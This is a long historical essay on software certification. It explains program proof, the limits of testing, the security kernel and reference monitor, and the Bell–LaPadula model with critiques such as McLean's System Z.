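# Why certifiers stopped promising flawless software: the history of safety and security certification

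## What certification, proof and assurance mean

Software certification is an authority's formal approval of a computer system for a stated use, based on evidence about the system itself or how its developers made it. Aviation regulators certify aircraft whose controls run on software, and government security agencies certify products such as operating systems, smart cards and backup programs. In the late 1960s, some people in the field hoped that certifiers would eventually approve software proved to always meet its requirements, but they had given up that aim by the 1990s.

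Certification grew out of two traditions, safety and security. Safety means the absence of unacceptable harm, regardless of which parts fail or what the weather does, while security means that an adversary trying to steal, alter or block something does not succeed. The US Federal Aviation Administration separates the two in the definitions in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which include gusts, lightning and bird strikes among the outside events that a safety analysis must consider, but exclude sabotage.

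### Who certifies, and on what evidence

Rushby (2011) writes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that all certification comes down to examining an argument that evidence about a system justifies certain claims about it. Some of the evidence, such as tests and proofs, concerns the product. The rest concerns the process, such as the developers' qualifications or a record that two engineers reviewed each module. Process evidence supports claims about the product only indirectly. A record of reviews, for example, is useful only if reviews of that kind tend to find faults.

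In aviation, the FAA approves complete aircraft and engines, never software alone, because regulators have learned from experience that many hazards arise from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems. Manufacturers' own engineers, approved by the FAA, do much of the checking. Rushby grants that this looks like a conflict of interest. The argument for it is that these engineers may know their system better than any outside reviewer could, and that it lets the FAA put more people on the job.

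A recent certificate shows how security certification routinely works. In February 2026 Italy's cybersecurity agency, the Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale (2026), certified one release of a backup program, the Commvault Platform. A laboratory in Budapest had evaluated it for fourteen months, supervised by the agency's certification body. The laboratory examined the design documents and user guidance, reran all the developer's tests and added three of its own. It then searched for publicly known vulnerabilities and tried several attacks, such as guessing user names from the program's replies. It concluded that the program could resist an attacker of "basic" potential.

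The approval applies only to that version in the configuration the laboratory tested, and only if the buyer's installation meets a list of assumptions. The evaluation covered the backup of one virtual machine but not the library that does all of the program's encryption. The agency offers no endorsement or warranty, and it tells buyers that the certification "is not a guarantee that no vulnerabilities exist".

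The laboratory worked to Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for security evaluation. Its introduction gives the same warning in general terms, that an evaluation is meaningful only for the properties the evaluators examined and the methods they used. Buyers can easily miss this. In March 2025 Clavister (2025), a network security company, announced a certificate for its "AI-powered" software, and later clarified that the certificate did not cover the AI functions. A certificate also does not settle whether an organisation should start using the product. Common Criteria leaves that decision, which it calls accreditation, to whoever is responsible for the whole installation, including the parts that are not computers.

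### Three claims behind an approval

Assurance is the grounds for confidence that a system meets its requirements, as distinct from the functions the system offers. If two computers require a password, but a team has examined every line of one computer's password-checking code and nobody has examined the other's, the computers have the same function but very different assurance. The FAA defines development assurance as the planned and systematic work that substantiates, "to an adequate level of confidence", that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation.

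That leaves open what the confidence is confidence in. A certifier who signs an approval could mean any of these:

1. The software never violates its requirements (flawlessness).
2. The software fails less often than a stated rate, such as once in so many hours of operation (a rate).
3. The developers built the software with a stated degree of care (care).

One violation is enough to refute a claim that software is flawless. A claim about its failure rate becomes doubtful only when failures are too frequent. A claim that its developers took care can remain true however badly the software behaves, provided they did the work they said they did.

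People have variously wanted certification to establish flawlessness, a low enough failure rate, or care in development. Bernard Peters of the US National Security Agency asked for flawlessness in 1967, when time-sharing had begun to put several users' data in one machine's memory at once. He wanted the code that takes over from a user's program after an interruption "certified as error free for all possible inputs and timing", as MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) recount in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*. Aviation regulators state their goals for the aircraft as failure rates, but they ask for care in developing its software. The DO-178B guidelines, which the industry adopted in 1992, list 66 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 28 for software whose failure would have only minor effects. The objectives cover plans, reviews, tests and the tracing of each requirement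 into the code, among other things.

Rushby finds a conundrum here. The tolerable failures are a matter of rates, but the objectives are all about correctness, and for more dangerous software the developers simply meet more of them. It is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour. He takes his answer from earlier work by other researchers. Suppose that "perfect" software is software that never suffers a safety failure, however long it runs. A certifier need not believe that a given program is perfect, only that it has some probability of being so. Then, for a system that acts on demand,

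P(failure on a demand) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure on a demand, if imperfect).

If a nuclear regulator judges from the developers' care that the chance of imperfection is below one in ten, and tests show that even an imperfect version would fail less than once in 100 demands, the overall chance of failure per demand is below one in 1,000. Care thus lowers the expected failure rate by supporting a belief that the software may be flawless. The regulator's judgement is the weak step, because somebody has to put a number on how likely a given amount of care makes perfection. Rushby thinks that DO-178B seems to work rather well, but that nobody knows exactly how well, or why.

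### Why testing cannot establish flawlessness

Running a program on every possible input would show whether it was flawless, at least if its output depended on nothing else, but the number of inputs can make this impractical. For example, a routine that divides one 64-bit whole number by another has 2^64 possible values for each number, so there are 2^128 pairs to test, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A computer that tested a billion pairs a second would need roughly 10^22 years, nearly 800 billion times the age of the universe. A billion such computers working together would still need about eleven trillion years.

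Exhaustive testing works for very small problems. At the same speed, a routine with a single 32-bit input takes about four seconds. Each extra bit doubles the time, so a routine with two 32-bit inputs takes 585 years. An operating system would take far longer still, because its behaviour also depends on what its users did earlier and exactly when each event arrives.

Testers therefore try only a sample of the possible inputs. Suppose the division routine gives a wrong answer for exactly one pair of numbers. A tester who tries random pairs for a year, at a billion a second, has about one chance in 10^22 of finding it. The error hardly affects a claim about the failure rate, because users who supply random numbers will almost never hit that pair either. But it makes a claim of flawlessness false, and an adversary may search for that exact pair.

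MacKenzie and Pottinger describe two kinds of knowledge about a program, inductive and deductive. Testing is inductive because testers infer from the program's success in the cases they tried that it will probably work in others. A deductive proof can cover all the cases with one argument.

### A proof of a five-line program

*An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) showed how to reason from a program's text to the results of running it. It built on a method that Robert Floyd had devised for flowcharts. One of its examples is a routine that divides by repeated subtraction. In the version below, := means "set the variable on the left to the value on the right".

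```
r := x
q := 0
while y ≤ r do
    r := r - y
    q := q + 1
```

The routine should divide x by y and leave the quotient in q and the remainder in r. A proof needs an exact statement of that intention, called the specification, which here has two parts. The precondition, which must hold before the program starts, is that x and y are non-negative whole numbers. The postcondition, which must hold when the program finishes, is that x = r + y × q and r < y. Hoare wrote such statements in the form P {Q} R, meaning that if P is true before program Q begins, then R is true when Q finishes.

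The reasoning turns on one relation, x = r + y × q, which holds before and after every pass through the loop.

- After the first two lines r equals x and q is 0. So r + y × q is x + 0, and the relation holds.
- Suppose the relation holds at the start of a pass. The pass lowers r by y and raises q by 1, so the new total is (r − y) + y × (q + 1). That simplifies to r + y × q, which was already equal to x. The relation still holds. And since the loop runs only when y ≤ r, the subtraction never makes r negative.
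- The loop stops only when y ≤ r is false, which means that r < y. Together with the relation, that is the postcondition.

With x = 17 and y = 5, the pair (r, q) takes the values (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and r + 5q is 17 each time. The argument doesn't depend on these values of x and y, so its few lines cover all 2^128 pairs of inputs.

If y is zero, however, the loop subtracts nothing from r and never ends. The proof is still valid, because a statement in Hoare's notation applies only if the program finishes. He recommended proving this "conditional" correctness and dealing with endless loops separately. Adding y > 0 to the precondition fixes this loop, because r must then fall by at least 1 on every pass and cannot go below zero.

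### What the proof takes for granted

The zero case is a small example of the most troublesome assumption, that the specification expresses what people want. Suppose the postcondition omitted r < y. Then the first two lines of the program, which set r to x and q to 0, would satisfy the specification by themselves, because x = r + y × q would be true. A program with only those lines could be proved correct even though it would not divide. Real systems have the same weakness. Rushby, drawing on incident reports and anecdotal evidence, concluded that essentially all failures of flight software came from wrong requirements and none from programming errors. He therefore distinguishes correctness, judged against the written requirements, from perfection, judged against the requirements that the developers should have written.

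The proof also covers only the text of the program, but the processor runs the machine instructions that a compiler produces from that text. A compiler that mistranslated y ≤ r as y < r would produce a routine that divides 10 by 5 and reports a quotient of 1 with 5 left over. Tests can catch such a fault, which a proof about the text would miss, because they run the translated program on the real machine, though only in the cases that the testers try. Rushby gives distrust of compilers as one reason aviation guidelines require so much testing.

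A proof also depends on the hardware, because computers hold numbers of limited size. Hoare listed three things that may happen when a program adds 1 to the largest of them: the program halts, the result stays at the largest number, or it goes back to zero. The division routine avoids this problem when y is positive, because neither r nor q ever exceeds x, but proofs about many other programs have to assume one of the three outcomes. Finally, the proof of the division routine assumes that no other program or device changes r halfway through the loop.

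The list of assumptions is longer for a complete system. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system core, have proved that its code meets a specification. On some processors the proof extends to the compiled program, so they need not trust the compiler. *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions: that about 340 lines of hand-written low-level code (on ARM processors) are correct, that some 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the system in a sound state, that the hardware behaves as modelled, and that no attached device overwrites the core's memory. The proof that secrets do not leak excludes leaks through timing. The developers also rely on the program that checks the proof, though they think an error there is very unlikely. They acknowledge that users may expect behaviour that none of the proved properties captures.

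The developers defend this list by arguing that an engineer who has to check a few small, explicit items is much better off than one who has to check many thousands of lines of code. That seems right, but it shows only that proof leaves less to doubt. A physical system can still fail, and the developers themselves say that a cosmic ray can upset the result. Hoare was more hopeful in 1969. He wrote that once people had proved the program, the compiler and the hardware correct with mathematical certainty, only the reliability of the electronics would limit their confidence, provided that the user's intentions could be described rigorously.

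### Design proof and code proof

The proof of the division routine is a code proof, which shows that an actual program satisfies its specification. Much of the early work on secure operating systems aimed instead at what MacKenzie and Pottinger call design proof, which shows that the specification is correct in terms of a formal model of security and involves no code.

Suppose a specification lets a user read a file only if the user's clearance is at least as high as the file's classification. A design proof might show that, under this rule and the others in the specification, no sequence of requests lets an uncleared user read a secret file. If the programmer then types the comparison the wrong way round, the design proof is still valid, but the uncleared user can read the file. Only a code proof would rule out that mistake. But a code proof alone shows only that the program follows its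 specification, and the specification itself might permit the leak.

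## 1967–1972: Why certifiers expected systems without flaws

Certifiers came to hope for flawless systems because some programming theorists believed they were learning to write programs without errors, and because the US military wanted to use computers in a way that seemed to require such programs.

### The theorists' forecast

In October 1968 NATO held a conference on software engineering in Garmisch, Germany. Historians usually describe it as the moment when experts admitted to a "software crisis", in which programs were late, expensive and unreliable because more powerful computers had led people to attempt more than they could manage. Haigh (2010), in *Crisis, What Crisis?*, broadly accepts this account but argues that the crisis was narrower. He found the phrase only in the editors' text in the proceedings, never in the discussions they quoted. Almost all the participants were researchers,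 and the crisis they had in mind concerned operating systems and programming languages rather than programs for company accounts. Security certifiers would soon have to judge operating systems.

Proof seemed to offer a solution. In 1967 Robert Floyd showed how to prove properties of a program drawn as a flowchart. The prover attaches to each arrow a statement that should be true whenever the program passes along it, then checks for each box that if the statement on the way in is true, the statement on the way out must be true as well. If every box passes, the statement at the exit is true whenever the program gets there. As with the division routine, proving that it does get there is a separate step. Hoare's method of 1969 moved the statements from the flowchart into the program's text. Both methods split the proof about a whole program into many small proofs about its parts.

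In his 1972 Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra based a forecast on this kind of reasoning. He described a possible future in which, "well before the seventies have run to completion", programmers would build the kinds of systems that then strained their ability with a few percent of the labour required at the time, and these systems would be "virtually free of bugs". He thought the two improvements went together because programmers wasted much of their time removing errors they should never have introduced.

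Such a revolution needed people to recognise the problem, an economic reason to solve it, and a technical means. Dijkstra thought people had recognised the problem at Garmisch. As for the economic reason, he observed that a system's software often cost about as much as its hardware, and that manufacturers expected hardware prices to fall tenfold in the next decade. If programming stayed as it was, software would rise from half the total cost to about 91 percent, and he did not believe society would accept this.

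His case for the technical means began with restricting programmers to programs that a person can follow. They should give up the goto statement, for example, which lets a program jump from one place to another, and should never write a loop without stating the relation it preserves and proving that it ends. This would leave them with far fewer choices, and easier ones. He also argued that they should develop the proof and the program together. Proving a finished program only adds to the work, but asking first what a convincing proof would look like helps the programmer find a good design. Testing could not replace proof, because it could show that bugs were present but was "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence".

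The rest of the case concerned size. Some people held that programming effort grew with the square of a program's length, so that a program 100 times as long would take 10,000 times the effort. Dijkstra thought that good use of abstraction could keep effort in proportion to length. He expected further help from simpler programming languages and from dividing systems into layers. The argument about size mattered most for operating systems, but it was the weakest part of the case. His evidence for proportional growth was that he had looked for a reason it should be impossible and had not found one. He also admitted that experimental evidence for the benefits of layering was hard to collect.

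The economic argument also had a flaw. In *Programming methodologies, their objectives and their nature*, Dijkstra recalled giving a talk on proof at a large software house whose managers preferred to sell a product so buggy and badly documented that the customer would need a maintenance contract.

### Time-sharing puts strangers in one memory

Dijkstra was speaking to programmers, who would have been delighted with systems virtually free of bugs. Military security officers had reason to ask for more because of time-sharing.

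Early computers worked in batches. Users handed in programs on punched cards or paper tape, the computer ran them one after another, and the users came back later for the results. Between jobs, operators could quickly and cheaply clear sensitive data from the machine and lock the tapes away. Steven Lipner, in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, recalls that defence and intelligence agencies simply ran their batch computers in locked vaults.

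A time-sharing computer runs each program for a short interval and then switches to the next, so quickly that everyone at a terminal seems to have the machine to themselves. By 1963 a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could serve 24 people at once. Users could correct their programs as they worked instead of waiting hours to see whether a run had succeeded, and the expensive processor spent less time idle. To switch so quickly, the computer kept several users' programs and data together in its main memory, separated only by the operating system and some simple hardware.

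At a university this was a modest problem. One student's program had to be kept from overwriting another's, but MacKenzie and Pottinger point out that few people worried about students reading each other's data, and users could share their files with anyone they liked. In the armed services, users may share classified information only with people who have the right clearance. The services could avoid the difficulty by clearing every user for the most secret data in the machine, or by buying separate computers. Neither option suited the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which ran a largely unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally used the same aircraft and crews for secret missions. By 1970 it wanted to handle those missions on mainframes that people without clearance would also use.

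This was a demand for multilevel security, in which one computer serves users with different clearances. Clark Weissman's *Security Controls in the ADEPT-50 Time-Sharing System* described a Defense Department-funded prototype built for such use, and noted that nobody had yet certified a time-sharing system for it. In 1969, an Air Force review advised against relying on ADEPT-50 because its risks and limitations were too great.

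### An error-free monitor, or a probability of disclosure

At a computer conference in 1967, Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency told his audience to treat users' programs as hostile. Some computers on the market stopped a program from writing outside its own area of memory but not from reading there, which was just as serious if the memory held secrets. The greatest danger was in the monitor, as people then called the operating system. When an interrupt stopped a user's program, the monitor took over with access to all of memory, and a mistake at that moment could expose anything. Peters wanted an authority to certify this code as error-free.

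Peters proposed to confine unrestricted access to "a few well-tested units" of code, and he thought that a properly designed monitor would probably cost no more than 10 percent extra. But tests could not show that even a few units were error-free unless the units were tiny, and Peters did not mention proof in this context. He also did little more than sketch a design for such a monitor, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger, so the 10 percent was a guess about something nobody had built.

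In October 1967 the Defense Department set up a task force on computer security under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation, a research institute. The task force delivered its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, in February 1970. It concluded that existing technology could provide acceptable security in a closed environment, where every user had a clearance and worked at a guarded terminal on a protected line, but not in an open one, with uncleared users at unguarded terminals. Directives at the time prohibited systems that several users shared, and the task force wanted the department to relax them so that people could gain experience with such systems.

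Ware's group did not ask for flawless systems. It thought it "almost impossible" to identify and guard against every way a system might fail, and wrote that operating systems were too large to test exhaustively. Ideally, it wanted the certifier to estimate the probability that a system would disclose a secret. The certifier would list every piece of hardware and software that performed a security function, estimate how likely each was to fail, and combine the estimates. For example, if a system depended on 20 such functions, and each independently had a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one would fail that year would be about 2 percent.

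That arithmetic suits a circuit that wears out, but not a loophole in the design, which an attacker needs to find only once and can then use at will. The Defense Science Board group called such loopholes probably the most serious risk in system software, and thought that a clever attacker might search for them. But it had no method for finding them all, and Major Roger Schell of the Air Force complained that it had listed problems while offering almost no solutions.

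### The malicious user

Schell's commanding officer pressed him to get experts to back his plans, which led to a panel that met six times between February and September 1972. Its members included Lipner, Weissman and two people from the National Security Agency. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (James Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's findings, which were much more alarming than Ware's.

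The obstacle to certification was what the panel called the malicious user, a person with legitimate access who writes programs to reach data he has no right to see. The panel was not much concerned with accidents. In Anderson's second volume it remarked that, if security professionals were right in what they said informally, shared computers disclosed secrets by accident less often than people handling paper documents did. If a tolerable rate of accidents had been enough, certifiers might have approved some of these systems already.

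The hardware of the time checked each memory address a user's program used and blocked any outside the program's own area. But the program had to ask the operating system to read a file or print a page, and the operating system usually ran with this check switched off. The attacker therefore looked for a request that would make the operating system fetch or change something the attacker's own program could not reach. A typical operating system had more than 100,000 instructions, nearly all of which ran with unrestricted access, so a mistake almost anywhere might make such an attack possible.

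"Tiger teams", groups of experts who tried to break into a system with its owner's permission, had been finding such mistakes. The panel knew of no team that had failed. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, later described several such tests, some of them done after the panel reported. On an IBM computer that held sensitive procurement data, his team asked for the password file by name and the computer printed it. The team also attacked Multics, a time-sharing system developed at MIT and sold by Honeywell, which had the best security design the team encountered. Multics checked whether a user had the right to make a request before carrying it out, but the team found that the user could change the request in between. Honeywell corrected the flaws, and the team broke into the new version through a hole that the corrections had opened. Schell wrote this while campaigning to restore money for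 his own solution, and he described only tests he had taken part in, but the details are specific and agree with what the panel had found.

Even a failed attack would have been of little use to a certifier. The panel pointed out that if a tiger team did not get in, one could conclude only that the system's security was unknown. Dijkstra made the same objection to checking programs with test data.

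The panel also did not think that owners could secure their systems by fixing one flaw at a time. After one successful attack on a large system, its user and manufacturer spent 10 to 15 person-years making more than 250 changes to it. A second attack then succeeded in less than one person-week. The panel called this approach "futile" for multilevel security and estimated what the alternatives would cost for each type of system.

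| What the owner does | Cost to the owner | Cost to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the system as it is | Nothing | $3,000 |
| Repairs the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrites selected parts | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesigns and rewrites everything | $10 million | "blocked" |

The first two rows drew on experience with real attacks. The last was a forecast, since nobody had yet built a system of that kind. It is also the only row in which the attacker cannot succeed by spending more, so only that row amounts to a claim of flawlessness.

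The panel estimated that doing nothing cost about $100 million a year. It started from the roughly $347 million that the Air Force spent annually on computer staff, equipment and their physical protection. It judged that separate machines, night-time secret shifts, extra clearances and similar precautions raised the cost of a system by 40 percent on average. Without them, the Air Force would have spent $248 million ($347 million divided by 1.4), which is $99 million less. The 40 percent was the panel's own estimate, from a range of 10 percent to more than 100, so the total could easily have been half or twice as large, but a research programme would have been cheap even compared with half of it.

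### The reference monitor and the security kernel

If repairs could not make an operating system secure, its designers would have to build security in from the start. The panel based its plan on an idea called the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. A cargo clerk's row might have "read" and "write" in the column for the freight list and nothing in the column for the file of secret missions. If the clerk's program tries to read the secret file, the monitor finds an empty cell and blocks the attempt.

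MacKenzie and Pottinger credit Schell with formulating the idea. Internal notes that Schell, Downey and Popek wrote in the second half of 1972 influenced the panel's report. The panel itself credited earlier academic work by Butler Lampson, Scott Graham and Peter Denning, and took its table of permissions from Graham and Denning.

The reference monitor was only a concept. The hardware and software that put it into practice had to meet three requirements:

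1. Nobody can tamper with it. Otherwise an attacker could simply switch off the checks or edit the list.
2. It checks every attempt, including those of the operating system. Any program that escaped the checks would become part of the security machinery, and certifiers would have to examine it just as thoroughly.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise no one could know that it met the first two requirements, or that its decisions were correct.

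The panel assessed GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer, against these requirements. Attackers had repeatedly broken into it, which showed that it could not protect itself. The hardware checked users' programs but not most of the operating system. Treating the operating system itself as the reference monitor would have meant a monitor of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. The panel thought much the same was true of every other system on the market.

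The panel proposed gathering all the software that enforced security into one small part of the operating system, the security kernel. The kernel would sit directly on the hardware, with the rest of the operating system on top of it. The panel preferred computers that used descriptors, which are entries recording which areas of memory a program may use and whether it may read, write or execute what is there. The hardware consults a descriptor at every access, so the checks take little time. Most of the operating system could then run with only the rights of the user it was serving. A mistake in the printing routine might still ruin a printout, but the routine could not print a file that the user had no right to read.

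A small kernel mattered because it left certifiers less code to trust. In an ordinary operating system they had to trust 100,000 instructions or more, but with a kernel they had to trust only the instructions inside it. If a kernel had 5,000 instructions, they would have a twentieth as much to examine. If the effort of proof grew with the square of a program's length, which Dijkstra hoped it would not, the work would shrink by a factor of 400. In its second volume the panel wrote that making the mechanism small enough to check was the same as making it "capable of being proved to be correct". Elsewhere in that volume it spoke of exhaustive testing instead, so it evidently cared less about the method than about covering every case.

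The panel's plan for a certified system had four steps. Researchers would first write a mathematical model of a secure system, stating who may do what and which threats the system must resist, and prove that the model was secure. They would then turn the model into a kernel design in stages, proving at each stage that the design still matched the model. Next, programmers would write the kernel, using structured programming (the disciplined style that Dijkstra advocated) and program proof to make sure that the code matched the design. Finally, they would fit the kernel to existing software, probably Multics, and build a version for one Air Force customer. The panel said much less about how to prove the code than about how to prove the design.

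The panel was explicit about some of the limits. The kernel would not protect against an impostor logging in under another user's name, someone tapping an unprotected line, or a hardware failure. A compiler might insert a hidden way in, so somebody would have to certify the compiler or check its output independently. Within those limits, the panel promised that one computer would serve users of any clearance with "no risk" that anything a user did would give him classified information he was not authorised to have. The computer could even run system programs written by strangers, because a trap door outside the kernel would give access only to what the user could already reach. The panel used the word "certify" less carefully, explaining it as "be convinced" in one place and "guarantee" in another.

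The panel proposed to spend $8 million over six years on the prototype, about half of it on computer support. Related work, such as secure terminals, stopgaps for existing systems and longer-term research, would add nearly $22 million. The panel budgeted $300,000 for certifying the finished kernel, less than 4 percent of the prototype's budget, which suggests that it, like Peters, expected the last step to be fairly easy once the design was right. Yet it also listed the kernel's size among the things that people could only guess at until someone had designed one, and the whole argument for proof depended on that size. Before the report came out, Schell's group had already begun to pay for the first step, a mathematical model of security, and one of the teams it supported produced what became known as the Bell–LaPadula model.

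## 1972–1987: A mathematical definition of a secure system

Proving that a kernel is secure requires an exact definition of "secure". David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote the most influential definition between 1972 and 1976 at the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor. Ware's group had wanted a probability of disclosure, but Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, insisted on "absolute rather than probabilistic determinacy". They wanted to certify that no compromise would occur inside the computer, which they noted was only part of the whole system.

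### Subjects, objects and levels

The model describes a computer as a set of subjects that use objects. Subjects are running programs, each acting for a user. Objects hold information, and most are files. Every object has a classification and every user has a clearance, and both come from the same set of levels.

A level combines a grade (Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) with any number of categories, such as nuclear weapons. One level dominates another if its grade is at least as high and it includes all the other's categories. Top Secret without the nuclear category therefore does not dominate Secret with it, so someone with only that Top Secret clearance may not read a Secret nuclear document. A subject also has a current level, which may be lower than its user's clearance. An officer with a Top Secret clearance might work at Unclassified while writing to a supplier.

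An access can observe an object, which takes information out of it, alter the object, which puts information in, or do both. In the model, read access only observes, append access only alters, and write access does both.

Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, put the model into simpler notation, in which ≥ means "dominates". The system is in a secure state if every access that subjects hold at that moment obeys three rules:

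1. **No read up**, which Bell and LaPadula called the simple security property. If a subject can observe an object, then the user's clearance ≥ the object's classification.
2. **No write down**, or the *-property (pronounced "star property"). If a subject can alter an object, then the object's classification ≥ the subject's current level. If it can observe an object, then its current level ≥ the object's classification.
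3. **Need to know**, or the discretionary security property. The system's table of permissions, like the one in the panel's reference monitor, lists the access.

The first and third rules came from the handling of paper documents. Under the second, if a subject can observe object A and alter object B, then B's classification ≥ the subject's current level ≥ A's classification, so information can move only to the same level or a higher one. The rules protect only secrecy, so a program working at Unclassified may append rubbish to a Secret file that it cannot read, if the table of permissions allows it.

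### How the *-property stops a Trojan horse

Security officers trust a cleared person not to copy a secret paragraph into an ordinary letter, but they have less reason to trust a program, which may do so without its user's knowledge. Daniel Edwards, a National Security Agency representative on Anderson's panel, introduced the term "Trojan horse" for a program that openly does a useful job while secretly breaking security.

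Suppose a clerk without a clearance writes a useful program for planning air routes, and a planner with a Secret clearance runs it at the Secret level. The program contains hidden instructions to copy the Secret file Missions into the Unclassified file Notes, which the clerk can read.

- The program asks to read Missions. The planner's clearance and current level are both Secret, and Secret ≥ Secret, so the kernel agrees. It could hardly refuse, since the planner needs the file for work.
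- The program asks to append to Notes. The *-property requires Unclassified ≥ Secret, which is false, so the kernel refuses.

The no-read-up rule alone would not have prevented the theft, because the program reads nothing above the planner's clearance and the clerk would later read only an Unclassified file.

The Trojan horse might instead lower its current level to Unclassified at the start. It could then append to Notes, but the *-property would stop it from reading Missions. If it opened Missions first, the kernel would refuse to lower its level while the file was open. But it could read Missions, close it, lower its level and write out the text from its own memory. McLean pointed out this problem, which he had first heard from Debbie Cooper, in *Reasoning About Security Models* (1987). He thought the *-property made sense only if programs retained nothing when their level changed, so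 a kernel would have to erase their memory. Even then, the program could encode the secret in its choice of which Unclassified files to hold open, then check the list of open files after changing level. Rushby credits this covert channel to P. S. Tasker of MITRE.

### The Basic Security Theorem

Bell and LaPadula called a system secure if every state it could reach was secure. Since a computer can pass through an enormous number of states, nobody could check them one by one. Their Basic Security Theorem reduced the task to checking the starting state and the steps between states. In plain terms, a system is secure if and only if:

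- its initial state is secure;
- no step adds an access that would break a rule in the new state; and
- every step removes any existing access that would break a rule in the new state.

The last condition matters when levels change. If an officer reclassifies a Confidential file as Secret while a user with only a Confidential clearance has it open, the system must close it for that user.

The proof is by induction. The initial state is secure by assumption. Suppose the system is in a secure state and takes one more step. Every access in the new state was either added by that step or kept from the previous state. The second condition ensures that the added accesses obey the rules, and the third ensures that the kept ones do, so the new state is secure. Since the initial state is secure and each secure state leads only to another, every reachable state is secure. Conversely, if a step from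 a reachable state broke either condition, the new state would contain a forbidden access and the system would not be secure.

For Bell and LaPadula, this established "the relative simplicity of maintaining security". A kernel had to check only whether the next state was secure, not how the system had reached it or what might follow. They considered preventing deadlock, in which programs wait for each other forever, a harder kind of problem.

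In 1979 Schell concluded that theorems of this kind showed the kernel's design to be "penetration-proof", even against clever attacks its designers had never imagined. Certifiers would then need only to verify that the kernel implemented the model, rather than think of every possible attack.

Schell's claim depended on a bracketed condition, that the kernel "precisely follows the model". MITRE had built a small laboratory kernel, and Schell acknowledged that the evidence for its code came more from careful engineering and extensive testing than from mathematics. The theorem therefore supported a claim that the design was flawless, but gave much less support to the same claim about the program. Schell's claim also depended on whether the three rules captured what people meant by security.

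### Programs that had to break the rules

When MITRE tried to apply the model to its laboratory kernel, it soon found that the *-property was too simple. MacKenzie and Pottinger give the example of a print spooler, the program that places documents in queues for the printers. The spooler has to run at Top Secret to read Top Secret documents, but the *-property then forbids it from putting an Unclassified memo in the queue for an Unclassified printer. The designers could build separate printing arrangements for each level or exempt the spooler from the rule.

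Bell and LaPadula chose to exempt trusted subjects from the *-property in their 1976 report, which set out the model in its final form. These subjects still had to obey the no-read-up rule, but they could write down because somebody had judged that they would never mix information from different levels. Programs that backed up files or connected the computer to a network also needed this exemption.

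Each exemption reopened the route that the *-property had closed. If the spooler contained a mistake or a Trojan horse, it could put a Top Secret document in the Unclassified queue without violating the model. Certifiers therefore needed a separate proof for every trusted subject, showing that it would not leak even under attack. The Basic Security Theorem was no use in these proofs, because its definition of a secure state did not cover trusted subjects' writes to lower levels.

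These proofs could also go wrong in ways that were easy to overlook. Rushby recounts an example from T. Taylor in which a trusted program copies one Confidential file into another. During the copying, an untrusted program raises the first file's classification to Secret and adds Secret text. The trusted program then copies that text into the second file, which is still Confidential. Its programmer may have checked the levels correctly at the start but not realised that they could change before the copying finished. Forbidding changes to the classification of open files would prevent this particular leak.

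Electronic mail posed a more basic problem. An officer may want to quote an Unclassified paragraph from a Secret message in an Unclassified reply. The mail program then has to read a Secret file and write to an Unclassified one, the same steps as in the Trojan horse attack. The model's rules treat both cases alike because they apply to the labels on files rather than the information inside. Making the mail program a trusted subject would allow the reply, but it would also exempt most of the application from the rule meant to make it secure.

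Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory who worked on military message systems found the model nearly unusable for multilevel mail. In 1984 three of them, Carl Landwehr, Constance Heitmeyer and John McLean, published a model designed specifically for military message systems. It included a system security officer and gave users roles, such as one that let a person rather than a program take responsibility for lowering a classification.

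### System Z

McLean also doubted that the Basic Security Theorem was good evidence for the model. Some people had argued that the theorem was one reason for developers to trust it. In 1985, McLean's *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* replaced the *-property with roughly its reverse, so that a subject could write only to objects at or below its own level. Programs could then copy secrets into unclassified files, and McLean gave the Washington Post as an example of such a file. He then proved the same theorem for the new model. Marv Schaefer, another security researcher, had suggested the reversed rule and challenged him to prove the theorem for it.

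The trick works because the induction uses almost nothing about security. One could define a "secure" state as one with fewer than ten open files, and prove that a system stays secure if it starts with fewer than ten and no step takes it to ten or more. Bell and LaPadula's theorem is sound, apart from a minor slip about the initial state in the original wording. Gureghian, Hardin and Jaume later checked every step of the model's proofs with Coq, a theorem-proving program, in *A full formalisation of the Bell and La Padula security model*. McLean objected that the theorem gave no reason to think Bell and LaPadula had chosen the right definition of security.

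With his better-known example, System Z, McLean challenged the definition itself. He first circulated it on 22 June 1986 in the *Computer Security Forum*, an electronic newsletter, and published it in *Reasoning About Security Models* in 1987. MacKenzie and Pottinger date it to 1985, but it does not appear in McLean's paper of that year.

System Z starts in a secure state and has only one kind of action. Whenever a subject asks for access to an object, the system lowers every subject and object to the lowest level, adds the permission to the table and grants the access. If the clerk asks to read Missions, both the clerk and the file become Unclassified. The access then satisfies the no-read-up rule and the *-property because the two levels are equal, and the table lists it. Every state is secure by Bell and LaPadula's definition, so the whole system is too, even though anyone can read anything.

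Some readers of the newsletter dismissed System Z as "stupid" and "bizarre". Donald Good, who developed methods for proving programs at the University of Texas, replied in *The Foundations of Computer Security* (1986) that this missed the point. He argued that the test for accepting a system was at fault, because an adequate test should have rejected System Z. He also believed that probably every certificate issued under the US government's criteria up to then relied on this model.

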